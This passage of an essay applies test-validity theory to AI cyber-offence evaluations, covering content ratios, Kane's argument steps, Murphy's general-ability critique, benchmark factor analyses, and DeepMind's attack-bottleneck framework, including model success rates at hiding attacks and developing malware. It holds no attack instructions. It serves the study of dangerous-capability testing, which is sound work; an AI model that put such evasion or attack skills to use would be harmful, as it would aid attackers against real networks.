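When nine experts on a panel of ten call a hacking task essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. It is 1 if they all do, 0 if exactly half do, and negative if fewer than half do. One changed vote moves the ratio by 0.2 on a panel of ten and by 0.4 on a panel of five, so results from very small panels are unstable.

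A high ratio is good evidence that a task is relevant, but it is calculated for one task at a time. If the builder deleted half the tasks, the ratios of the others would stay the same. To find out what is missing, the experts have to compare the whole set of tasks with the definition of the subject.

Experts also judge the task, not the model's attempt at it. Nine out of ten would probably have said that finding an administrator's password is an essential skill, which would have given the 3CB password log challenge a ratio of 0.8. The experts still would not have learned that the models may have failed because they had trouble with long logs. A panel also cannot tell from reading a task whether a model that solves it will solve others like it. Some psychologists, notably Kevin Murphy, doubt that matching a test's content to its subject makes much difference to prediction.

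### From a performance to a decision

Six aspects are a lot to examine, and a company with two weeks until a release needs to know where to start. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, suggested writing out every step of reasoning between the performance and the decision, then testing the most doubtful assumptions first. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for medical educators, describes four steps in his approach: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The developer states the intended reasoning before collecting evidence, then judges whether the evidence supports it.

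Suppose our company requires extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 12 of the 14 tasks. The model passes 11, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards.

Scoring turns what the model did into the number 11, on the assumption that a pass or fail captures what mattered in each attempt. A program can reliably check a flag, but it can't tell whether the model obtained the flag by the intended means, or whether a failure came from a refusal, a broken server or a badly formatted command. A model that did nine tenths of the work gets the same zero as one that did nothing. The evaluator can find most of this missing information by reading the logs and repeating the failed tasks. These checks matter here because a single task wrongly scored as a failure would have changed the decision.

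In the next step, generalisation, the company infers from the score of 11 out of 14 how the model would do on all the tasks that someone could have written for these tactics. Cook and Hatala list the blueprint and the sample size as evidence for this step, so coverage contributes to the argument here. But the company has to assume that each task is typical of its tactic. Checking this requires more tasks for each tactic, and how many depends on how much results vary between tasks within a tactic.

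Extrapolation assumes that a model's success on simulated machines resembles its success against a real hospital or bank. The test could overstate real success, because many tests leave out the defenders that real networks have. It could also understate it, because real attackers can give the model better tools, correct its mistakes and try again later. To support this step, the company would need results from more realistic networks or a comparison between groups of people, such as the comparison of experts with novices that Cook and Hatala mention. If professional penetration testers and first-year students both passed about 11 of these tasks, the score would be a poor measure of the skills that make professionals dangerous. Adding a thousand more tasks of the same kind would strengthen the generalisation step but not the extrapolation step.

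The last step is the decision, which assumes that 12 passes is the right threshold. The taxonomy doesn't support that number. The company needs a reason to think that models above the threshold can cause a kind of harm that models below it can't, and it must weigh the burden of unnecessary safeguards against the harm that could result from missing a dangerous model.

Cook and Hatala illustrate this step with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many healthy men have high levels, the resulting biopsies do harm, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer. A hacking test could likewise be good enough for comparing two models but not for deciding whether to release either.

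Medicine also offers an example of a test with excellent content evidence but weak support for decisions based on its scores. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a checklist for assessing people who prepare a surgical robot for an operation. More than 50 experts from 13 countries had agreed on its content. The study still rates the step from scores to decisions as the least developed, and concludes that the checklist is suitable for feedback during training but not yet for accreditation. No published cyber test discussed so far has had a panel that large, and companies use cyber tests for decisions with much higher stakes than those in a training course.

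### How AI researchers have used these ideas

AI researchers have borrowed heavily from this tradition since 2025, partly because they found so little validation in their own field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

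Taxonomy-based tests do fairly well by the review's standards. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Someone who writes a task for every ATT&CK tactic has at least defined a range of tasks and chosen from it deliberately. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, and Bean and colleagues recommend that more benchmark authors use it or stratified sampling, which means drawing at random within each category. A stratified cyber test would need a large pool of tasks for each tactic, which a test with one handwritten task per tactic doesn't have.

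They also give an example of how a seemingly harmless rule for choosing test problems can make results misleading. People who write mathematics contests for contestants without calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers. A hacking test could mislead in the same way if its author chose only techniques that suit a text terminal.

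Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, focus on how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they think it reasonable to infer that it could do linear algebra from a textbook. Inferring that it reasons as well as a human expert would take much more evidence. For a claim about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook questions, they want evidence that the test covers the relevant content and that the result holds in other settings. For a claim about an abstract ability, they also want evidence that the score reflects that ability.

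This view is useful for someone who already has a test and can't replace it. The 14-task result may be inadequate for a claim about offensive capability but still support the claim that the model can probably solve other small challenges by these authors. Salaudeen and colleagues object to throwing out an evaluation just because it fails to support the most ambitious claim. Unlike Messick, they don't treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. If a score reliably predicts an outcome that matters, people may be able to use it to make that prediction even if they disagree about what it measures. For cyber tests, showing that a score does this would require records linking models' scores to the success of real attacks.

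In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about an ability but give too little guidance on defining the ability. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, which describes how an ability relates to tasks and to other abilities. A network for reasoning might include tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and might predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory but are unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would build tests for all of these, give them to many models and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

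ATT&CK groups behaviour by the attacker's aim and doesn't predict which skills go together, so it is not a map of this sort. Such a map for offensive capability might predict, for example, that models good at writing exploits are also good at ordinary programming, while success at moving through a network depends more on keeping track of a long operation. Freiesleben points out that researchers can easily give the same model many tests, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to take them. He also admits that when the correlations don't match the map, it's hard to know which is wrong, though he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

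The most direct criticism of taxonomies comes from Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks defined in advance, and 34% stated which risks they left out. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. Many of these benchmarks test for bias or willingness to answer harmful requests, so the percentages don't describe cyber tests in particular. But a coverage figure for a cyber test has the same weaknesses, because it treats every category as equally serious and counts only the categories already listed.

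One of their examples is AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its creators compared three earlier benchmarks with this taxonomy and found that the most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories. Yu and colleagues praise the comparison, but criticise the benchmark for providing little information about risks outside those documents and for testing only single exchanges. A benchmark built from a taxonomy will also tend to look more complete than others when judged against that taxonomy, as 3CB does with ATT&CK.

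In research cited for this view, prompts with the same label, "violent wrongdoing", fell into different groups, such as planning an attack and playing a role in a story. A test with one prompt for that label would measure one of these and miss the other, and its coverage would be the same whichever it measured.

### The objection that validity theory asks too much

Some theorists think that Messick and his successors put too much into the idea of validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it change the reading. Under this definition, the thermometer's validity doesn't depend on whether a hospital should admit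 everyone with a reading above 39 degrees.

Cizek similarly complains in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that people use the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Another worry is that if validation requires six kinds of evidence and an examination of social consequences, no company will finish it before a release, and a standard that everyone fails may have no effect.

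Messick answered the charge that he had overloaded the concept of validity by saying that values were already part of testing. Calling a score "offensive capability" instead of "puzzle-solving" affects how officials react to it, and he wanted people to examine such choices openly. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition of validity in the American professional standards for testing, which combines the interpretation of scores with their proposed use. Kane's method limits the workload by letting a team begin with the weakest assumption and stop when the evidence is good enough for the decision. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* acknowledges that his approach can overwhelm people who try to map every part of an argument, but maintains that they can use it productively without doing so.

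The simpler definition is also demanding, because a tester has to show that the model has an attribute called offensive capability and that this attribute causes its successes. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet do this for broad abilities of language models, since researchers who study their internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or facts about particular places. A single attribute may not even exist. If skill is as specific to the task as 3CB's creators concluded, no test of overall offensive capability could be valid under this definition, though a test of one narrow skill might be.

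Cizek's separation makes sense as a division of labour. Evaluators can defend their account of what a model can do, and a release committee or regulator can defend the threshold. This doesn't reduce the total work, because a company that acts on the score still needs both. The causal definition is most useful as a quick check on whether a particular test's score would go up if the model became more capable and nothing else changed. A test can fail this check when it is run on the public version of a model with strong safeguards, as might happen with Astra if a tester counted its refusals as failures.

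## The view that general ability matters more than matching content

An employer who needs mechanics can study the job, write a test that resembles it, and take the resemblance as a reason to expect high scorers to be good mechanics. Someone who writes a hacking task for each ATT&CK tactic reasons in much the same way. The industrial psychologist Kevin Murphy argued in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things* (2009) that an employer learns almost nothing about how well a test will predict performance by comparing its content with the job's.

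The argument starts from the finding that people's scores on different tests of ability nearly always correlate positively. A person who does well on a vocabulary test, for example, will probably also be above average at arithmetic and at reading diagrams. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it a positive manifold. They often summarise it with a general factor, *g*, a single number for each person that accounts for much of what the tests have in common. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* concerns how abilities correlate, not just how many of them a person has.

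Tests of ability also tend to correlate with performance at work. Murphy cites a study on predicting job performance subtitled "Not much more than g". If both kinds of correlation are positive, a test with the wrong content will still select many of the same applicants as a test with the right content.

### The misdirected batteries and the barrel of tests

In one of Murphy's examples, two employers each receive the test battery meant for the other. Murphy reasons that both would hire about as well as before, even though the content no longer matches the job, because applicants with a high total on one battery would usually have a high total on the other. In another example, someone draws four tests at random from a barrel of twenty. Those four should predict performance nearly as well as four that an expert had matched to the job.

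Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that every pair of tests in the barrel correlates at *r* = 0.5. The total score on *k* of the tests then correlates with the total on *k* different ones at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For four tests this is 2/2.5, or 0.8, although no two tests correlate above 0.5. Adding up the scores strengthens what the tests share, while what is specific to each test partly cancels out.

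Suppose also that the twenty tests' correlations with job performance range evenly from 0.2 to 0.4. If *v* is the average of these correlations for the four tests drawn, their total correlates with performance at

4*v* / √(4 + 12*r*).

An average draw has *v* = 0.3, which gives 0.38, and about two thirds of blind draws would fall between 0.34 and 0.41. An employer who knew the four best tests would get 0.49. The choice of tests therefore matters, but Murphy saw little evidence that matching content helps find the best ones. The positive correlations among the tests also limit how much any method of choosing can gain. Murphy, Dzieweczynski and Zhang (2009) made this point in the title of a companion study, *Positive manifold limits the relevance of content-matching strategies*. The limit depends on the size of *r*. If the tests were uncorrelated, the totals on two different sets of four would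 be uncorrelated too, and a misdirected battery could be worthless.

Murphy saw other uses for comparing a test with a job. The comparison makes applicants more willing to accept the test, helps an employer defend it in court, and makes it easier to see how the test was developed. Comparing a hacking test with ATT&CK has similar advantages, but on Murphy's view they are not evidence that the score predicts what a model will do.

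### The replies and Murphy's answer

Twelve papers replied to Murphy, including one by Binning and LeBreton and one by Guion. A central objection in this exchange was that a test's content defines what it measures. If a vocabulary test and a welding test predict supervisors' ratings of welders equally well, an employer may be able to use either to choose trainees, but only the welding test shows whether a person can weld.

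The critics also thought that content matters when testing whether someone can do a specific job now. General ability may predict well who will become a competent pilot after two years of training, but an airline that needs someone to fly a plane tomorrow has to know whether the applicant can already fly.

Tonowski (2009), in *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”*, called Murphy's main claim important but had reservations. He wrote that psychologists and lawyers don't usually separate "validity" from a test's relation to the job as sharply as Murphy did, that some testing strategies depend on tests that differ in content, and that for many people outside psychology, correlational evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. He expected Murphy's claim to have more effect on two other practices: transporting evidence about a test from one workplace to another, and building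 a case for a test from evidence about parts of jobs. Both usually involve showing that jobs are similar, which matters less if tests predict performance in most jobs.

In a rejoinder, *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?*, Murphy accepted that "content validity" has many meanings. But he found very little evidence in the twelve papers that content validation, as industrial psychologists usually do it, shows whether people who do well on a test will do well on the job. He thought its best use was to suggest hypotheses about what a test predicts that would still need checking.

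Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Murphy asks who will do better, while his critics were asking what a score means and what a person can already do. "This model is better at hacking than the last one" answers Murphy's kind of question. "This model can steal data from a company's network" is closer to the airline's question about the pilot, and a high score on other tasks is only indirect evidence for it. Murphy's advice on hypotheses also suggests a modest role for ATT&CK. The label on a Lateral Movement task gives evaluators a reason to expect that models which pass it will be better at moving through real networks, which they can then test.

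### One ability or several in language models

Murphy's argument depends on correlations, which researchers can calculate for AI by treating models as the test takers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark with the wrong content therefore ranks models almost the same way one with the right content would, as Murphy would have predicted.

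Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce all the correlations at once. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often compare the real scores with random data of the same size and keep only the factors larger than random data would produce. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with a public leaderboard of 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and only one factor was larger than chance.

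*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers many more models but only one family of tests, 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 for two sets that both involve looking up properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 for questions about sport and a logic puzzle called Web of Lies. Comparison with random data suggested five factors, although one was far larger than the rest.

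Other studies have found between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one. Zhu also summarises earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, Burnell and colleagues, and Maimon and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor; average correlation 0.73 |
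| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, with 75% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One factor; the first component has 79% of the total variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them, and Maimon and colleagues used a more generous rule than the comparison with random data. It also depends on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement between three factors and one as an example of what happens when researchers analyse whatever tests are available without first making sure that they cover the relevant abilities. Ten tests of reasoning and knowledge can't reveal a separate ability to stay hidden on a network.

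Transforming the scores can also change how dominant the first factor appears. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. A new statistical model included size and also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. It replaced the 72% factor with three factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so it seems to account for most of the change. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

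For Murphy's purposes, the number of factors matters less than how well general ability predicts a score on a new test. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation between models, while a more complicated prediction from three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was larger than chance could easily explain, but it reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The test was also easier than predicting a wholly unfamiliar kind of work, because when Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks, the other three stayed in the average.

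Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on these correlations by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the scores of models that took several of them. In the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed that one number could describe each model and found that this number predicted benchmark scores well. They also warned that it can't fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a second that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics, a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models. This small second component deserves some attention here because hacking is largely agentic work.

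### Correlations within cybersecurity

Unlike those studies, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on cybersecurity. The researchers analysed eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and tested ten models, from GPT-5.4 down to small models with special training in security. A single component accounted for 95.25% of the variance in scores, and they concluded that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. Adding more tasks to a benchmark may therefore add little to what it measures.

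Berriche and colleagues' other results don't fit Murphy's view well, although this one seems to support it strongly. In two of the benchmarks, models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify the group behind an attack. The two benchmarks ranked the ten models quite differently on each subject, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Leaving ties aside, 0.29 means that the benchmarks put about 65% of pairs of models in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Berriche and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to scoring rules, such as whether a model gets credit for naming an attacker by an alias.

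The 95% figure may also mean something different. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and write that they standardised the columns before the analysis. If they did exactly that, a large first component would show that the same tasks are hard for the ten models, but not that the tasks rank the models in the same order, which Murphy's argument requires. This reading would also make the low rank correlations less surprising.

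They also found that tasks with more similar content tended to rank the models more similarly, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two kinds of similarity. Content therefore seems to affect the ranking somewhat, even among tests of the same subject.

All of these benchmarks test knowledge or analysis, and none has the model break into a machine. Developers publish far fewer results for live attacks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for scores on four tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and, among the models it surveyed, found them only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation. The best evidence on hands-on tasks still comes from 3CB, where models' strengths differed from one challenge to another.

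### Ranking models and judging their level

An employer with one vacancy and fifty applicants needs a ranking. A test score that correlates with job performance is enough for this, because it doesn't matter much what a score of 70 means as long as the person with 70 will probably do better than the person with 60. But a decision about whether a model needs extra safeguards usually depends on whether the model has reached a certain level of capability, and we can't determine that from a correlation alone.

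The *Comparative Assessment* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench, 83.6 on CyberGym and about 70 on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym it scored 25 with two hours and 35 with six. If all four tests ranked every model in the same order, so that they correlated perfectly, an evaluator could use any of them to choose the best hacker. But the evaluator still wouldn't know whether GPT-5.6 Sol was near the top of the scale or barely a third of the way up, because that depends on how hard each test is.

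A common scale doesn't remove this difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 may not represent the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. The statistical model behind the scale determines the size of its steps. Epoch AI calls a value on its index an abstract number and offers a chart that converts it into an expected score on each benchmark.

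That conversion shows how evaluators could use general ability to estimate a level. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve to the results of models that have already taken it, and can then use the curve to estimate the score of a model that hasn't. An evaluator could do the same for an actual danger if there were enough measurements of it. For example, a company could have twenty older models attack a realistic copy of a hospital's network, plot their success against general ability, and estimate how a new model would do. The harder the attack, the fewer models will have managed any of it, and the more the estimate for the strongest model will depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

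Developers sometimes use a ranking to support a claim about a level. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used knowledge tests and hacking contests to assess a coding model. The scenarios of concern included the automated compromise of a well-protected company network from start to finish. Meta found that the model did no better than other open models and took this as support for a "moderate" level of cyber risk. The comparison is relevant to the release decision, because criminals who can already download an equally good model gain little from another one. But a new model could be no better than other open models even if all of them could break into well-protected companies. The "moderate" rating therefore needs separate evidence that the comparison models are only moderately dangerous.

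### Correlations among the strongest models

The high correlations in these studies come partly from comparing very unequal models. If a primary school pupil and a university student take the same twenty tests, the university student will probably score higher on all twenty, whatever the tests measure. Epoch AI says the same of its own results. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation even between benchmarks on which current models differ.

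Two tests can correlate much less among models of similar general ability than across all models. Suppose that two hacking tests correlate at 0.8 across all models because both depend on general ability, and that the other influences on the two scores are unrelated. In a group of models where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, the correlation falls to 0.5. Where it is a quarter as large, the correlation is only 0.2, and choosing the right test matters a good deal.

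Correlations fall but don't disappear when researchers remove some of the differences between generations. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Zhu removed the effect of release date, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range included no drop. There was still only one factor larger than expected by chance.

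Kearns also tried to predict the scores of the best models from those of the rest. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns set aside the highest fifth of the scores, fitted a prediction to the others, and tested it on the highest fifth. The average error of the new predictive model rose from 0.86 to 1.16. But the error fell on 13 tasks, perhaps because the best models' scores were closer together, and rose on six. On Web of Lies it was ten times as large. An evaluator who relied on general ability would have been about right for most tasks and badly wrong for a few. That might be acceptable in an ordinary hiring decision, but a single underestimated hacking skill could make a model dangerous.

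Easy tests make it even harder to compare strong models. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports that even small models correctly answer nearly all the easy and medium questions on two older tests of security knowledge. Once almost every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences may come from a few ambiguous questions or a badly formatted answer. Berriche and colleagues found that standardising how they ran the benchmarks changed the rankings of nine of ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

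Murphy's argument is therefore strongest when an evaluator compares a new model with one from two years ago, and weakest when comparing it with rivals released the same month. Its strength is somewhere in between when a company is deciding whether its new model is more capable than its last one.

### Training that separates cyber skill from general ability

People acquire many of their abilities together, through years of school and ordinary life, but an AI developer can choose what a model learns and could strengthen one skill without doing much for the others. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model with extra training in cybersecurity that competes with much larger models on security tests. The model scored 75.3% at linking reported vulnerabilities to the underlying type of software weakness. An estimate of its security knowledge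 based on its general ability or size would probably have been too low.

The evidence for such specialisation is weaker than it appears from the scores. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the benchmarks, all four of their security-trained models fell by three to seven places on a test of computer security knowledge. On the other benchmarks, some rose and others fell. Part of a specialised model's apparent advantage may therefore come from how a particular test processes its answers. These benchmarks also test knowledge rather than hands-on hacking.

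A developer could also do the opposite and filter material about exploits out of the training data. If this worked, the model might be excellent at programming but poor at hacking, and its general ability would make it look more dangerous than it was.

A general ability score might still help predict what such a model could become. Someone who obtained its weights could give it the missing training, and a generally capable model might learn faster or make better use of new tools. This is similar to an employer choosing trainees, the case where Murphy's argument works best. But hands-on hacking tasks are better evidence of what the model can do today.

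### When one task per category would be enough

On this view, a test with one task for each of 14 tactics could support a claim about overall offensive capability if three conditions held. Scores on the tasks would have to correlate positively with one another among the models the evaluator wants to compare, including models of similar strength. The total score would have to correlate with success in real attacks. None of the models could have had training that raised or lowered their hacking ability relative to their other abilities. For a claim about a level of danger, the evaluator would also need results linking particular total scores to particular amounts of harm.

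Nobody has shown that a hacking test meets the condition about real attacks. Even Zhu's work benchmarks, for which outcomes are much easier to collect, have so far been shown to predict only one another, not performance in actual jobs. The evidence on correlations also comes from large tests. The smallest of Kearns's 19 tasks had 146 questions, so one mistake hardly affected the score. A pass-or-fail result on a single hacking task is much noisier, so two such tasks would probably correlate less than two whole benchmarks, even if both tasks depended on the same ability.

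If the conditions held, the total would be useful because it combined 14 tasks, and covering 14 categories would add almost nothing. Nine tasks on Execution and five on Discovery would do about as well, like four tests from Murphy's barrel. Results for single categories would also mean little. If a model passed every task except Exfiltration, the best estimate of its skill at stealing data would rest mainly on the 13 passes, and the failure would look more like bad luck than a gap in its abilities. Someone who holds the coverage view would treat the failure as a useful finding about exfiltration.

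An evaluator could test which reading is better by writing another 14 tasks, all from two or three tactics, and giving both sets to models released at about the same time. If the two totals ranked the models in nearly the same order, the evaluator could ignore coverage when comparing models like these. If the rankings differed by more than they do between repeated runs of the same test, the choice of content matters, and the evaluator would need to decide which skills the test should measure.

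## The view that tests should follow the hardest steps of an attack

One way to choose those skills is to ask what stops or slows attackers today. A criminal might write a convincing email in an hour but need three months to find a flaw in a company's server. A model that finds the flaw in a day would shorten the attack by months, whereas faster email writing would save at most an hour. People who hold this view want most evaluation tasks to test steps like finding the flaw, and they would accept having no tasks in a category if attackers already find that step easy.

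### From misuse records to fifty challenges

Google DeepMind has worked out this approach in the most detail. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for attack stages that used to be demanding. They compare their method to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods. An evaluator could similarly track the resources needed to carry out a basket of typical attacks.

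Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. People had asked for help with researching known vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large collections of data. The researchers combined these records with databases of past incidents and chose seven typical attacks, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it stops working), intercepting traffic between two parties, two ways of abusing flaws in websites, and zero-day attacks, which use a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

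Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the costly steps. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed for each stage of the Cyber Kill Chain to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. The estimates assumed a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to money at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounts for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

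| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware or other tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on Objectives (such as stealing or destroying data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and Control (directing compromised machines) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

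If AI made Weaponization free, these attacks would cost 36% less on average, compared with only 3% less if it made Installation free. This difference is the argument for concentrating on bottlenecks, although the numbers are rough. Only one or two experts made the estimates for each attack, and a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the share for Actions on Objectives from 11% to 18%. The 10% threshold for calling a stage a bottleneck is also low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for 14%, and all seven would be bottlenecks.

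Rodriguez and colleagues picked 50 unpublished challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Some require the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in a single service or machine, some to avoid detection, and some to reach a larger goal in a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its attempts succeeded 40% of the time at operational security (hiding the attack and the attacker), 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information, and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that this model could not give attackers a breakthrough, but that other evaluations were neglecting evasion, where AI showed promise.

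Taking challenges from an existing library saved work, but the resulting tests follow the bottleneck analysis only loosely. The framework lists eight techniques under Exploitation and four under Weaponization, although the experts thought Weaponization cost more than three times as much. None of the three kinds of challenge involves deceiving a person, even though phishing is one of the seven attacks. The plan was also to measure how much AI lowers the cost of each bottleneck, for example by comparing its time with a human's. The published results are mostly success rates, and a 40% success rate at hiding doesn't show how much AI lowers the cost of hiding.

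Rodriguez and colleagues also want coverage. They criticize other tests for not covering every phase of an attack, include techniques from all seven stages in their own, and believe theirs is "the most comprehensive AI cyber risk evaluation framework published to date". Covering every stage and concentrating on the hardest ones are compatible at first, because evaluators have to examine a stage to learn how hard it is. The two aims conflict when evaluators divide a fixed number of tasks among the stages, since each task for an easy stage leaves one fewer for a hard stage.

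### Phishing and the price of a convincing email

AI may make little practical difference even at a step that attackers find hard. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps to estimate its frequency by showing whether a model can do the task. Evaluators still need to know whether attackers would bother to use the model, and what would happen if they did.

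Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. If the difficulty of writing fluent emails had been holding criminals back, attacks should have increased sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre did not see a notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, testing how well models write convincing emails may measure the wrong skill.

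These figures are suggestive, but they measure only the number of attacks. AI could make each email more persuasive or help criminals choose richer victims without changing that number much. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may also have been slow to adopt the new tools.

They built a small test of 100 prompts asking for help an attacker might want with routine work. One asks whether part of the Linux file system can be searched for passwords and keys. They describe the prompts as covering eight ATT&CK tactics, though their table also counts 16 prompts under a ninth, Privilege Escalation. No prompts cover Initial Access or Lateral Movement. They chose techniques that allowed a detailed question and an answer a program could check, and some tactics make little sense outside a particular attack.

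Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models, and each complied with at least 90% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate. The models saved time for people who already had some skill, but they didn't let complete novices carry out an attack or let anyone attack far more victims at once.

That judgment depends on what an attacker could do with a chatbot in 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves expected more danger from models that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack, which would save labour and let criminals attack more targets. Their more lasting proposal is to compare a model with the tools attackers already have. If a free program does a step reliably, a model that can also do it adds little, even if the step would take a person weeks by hand. DeepMind's survey excluded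 AI tools from its cost estimates but didn't separately measure what ordinary hacking software contributes.

### Simulated attacks from start to finish

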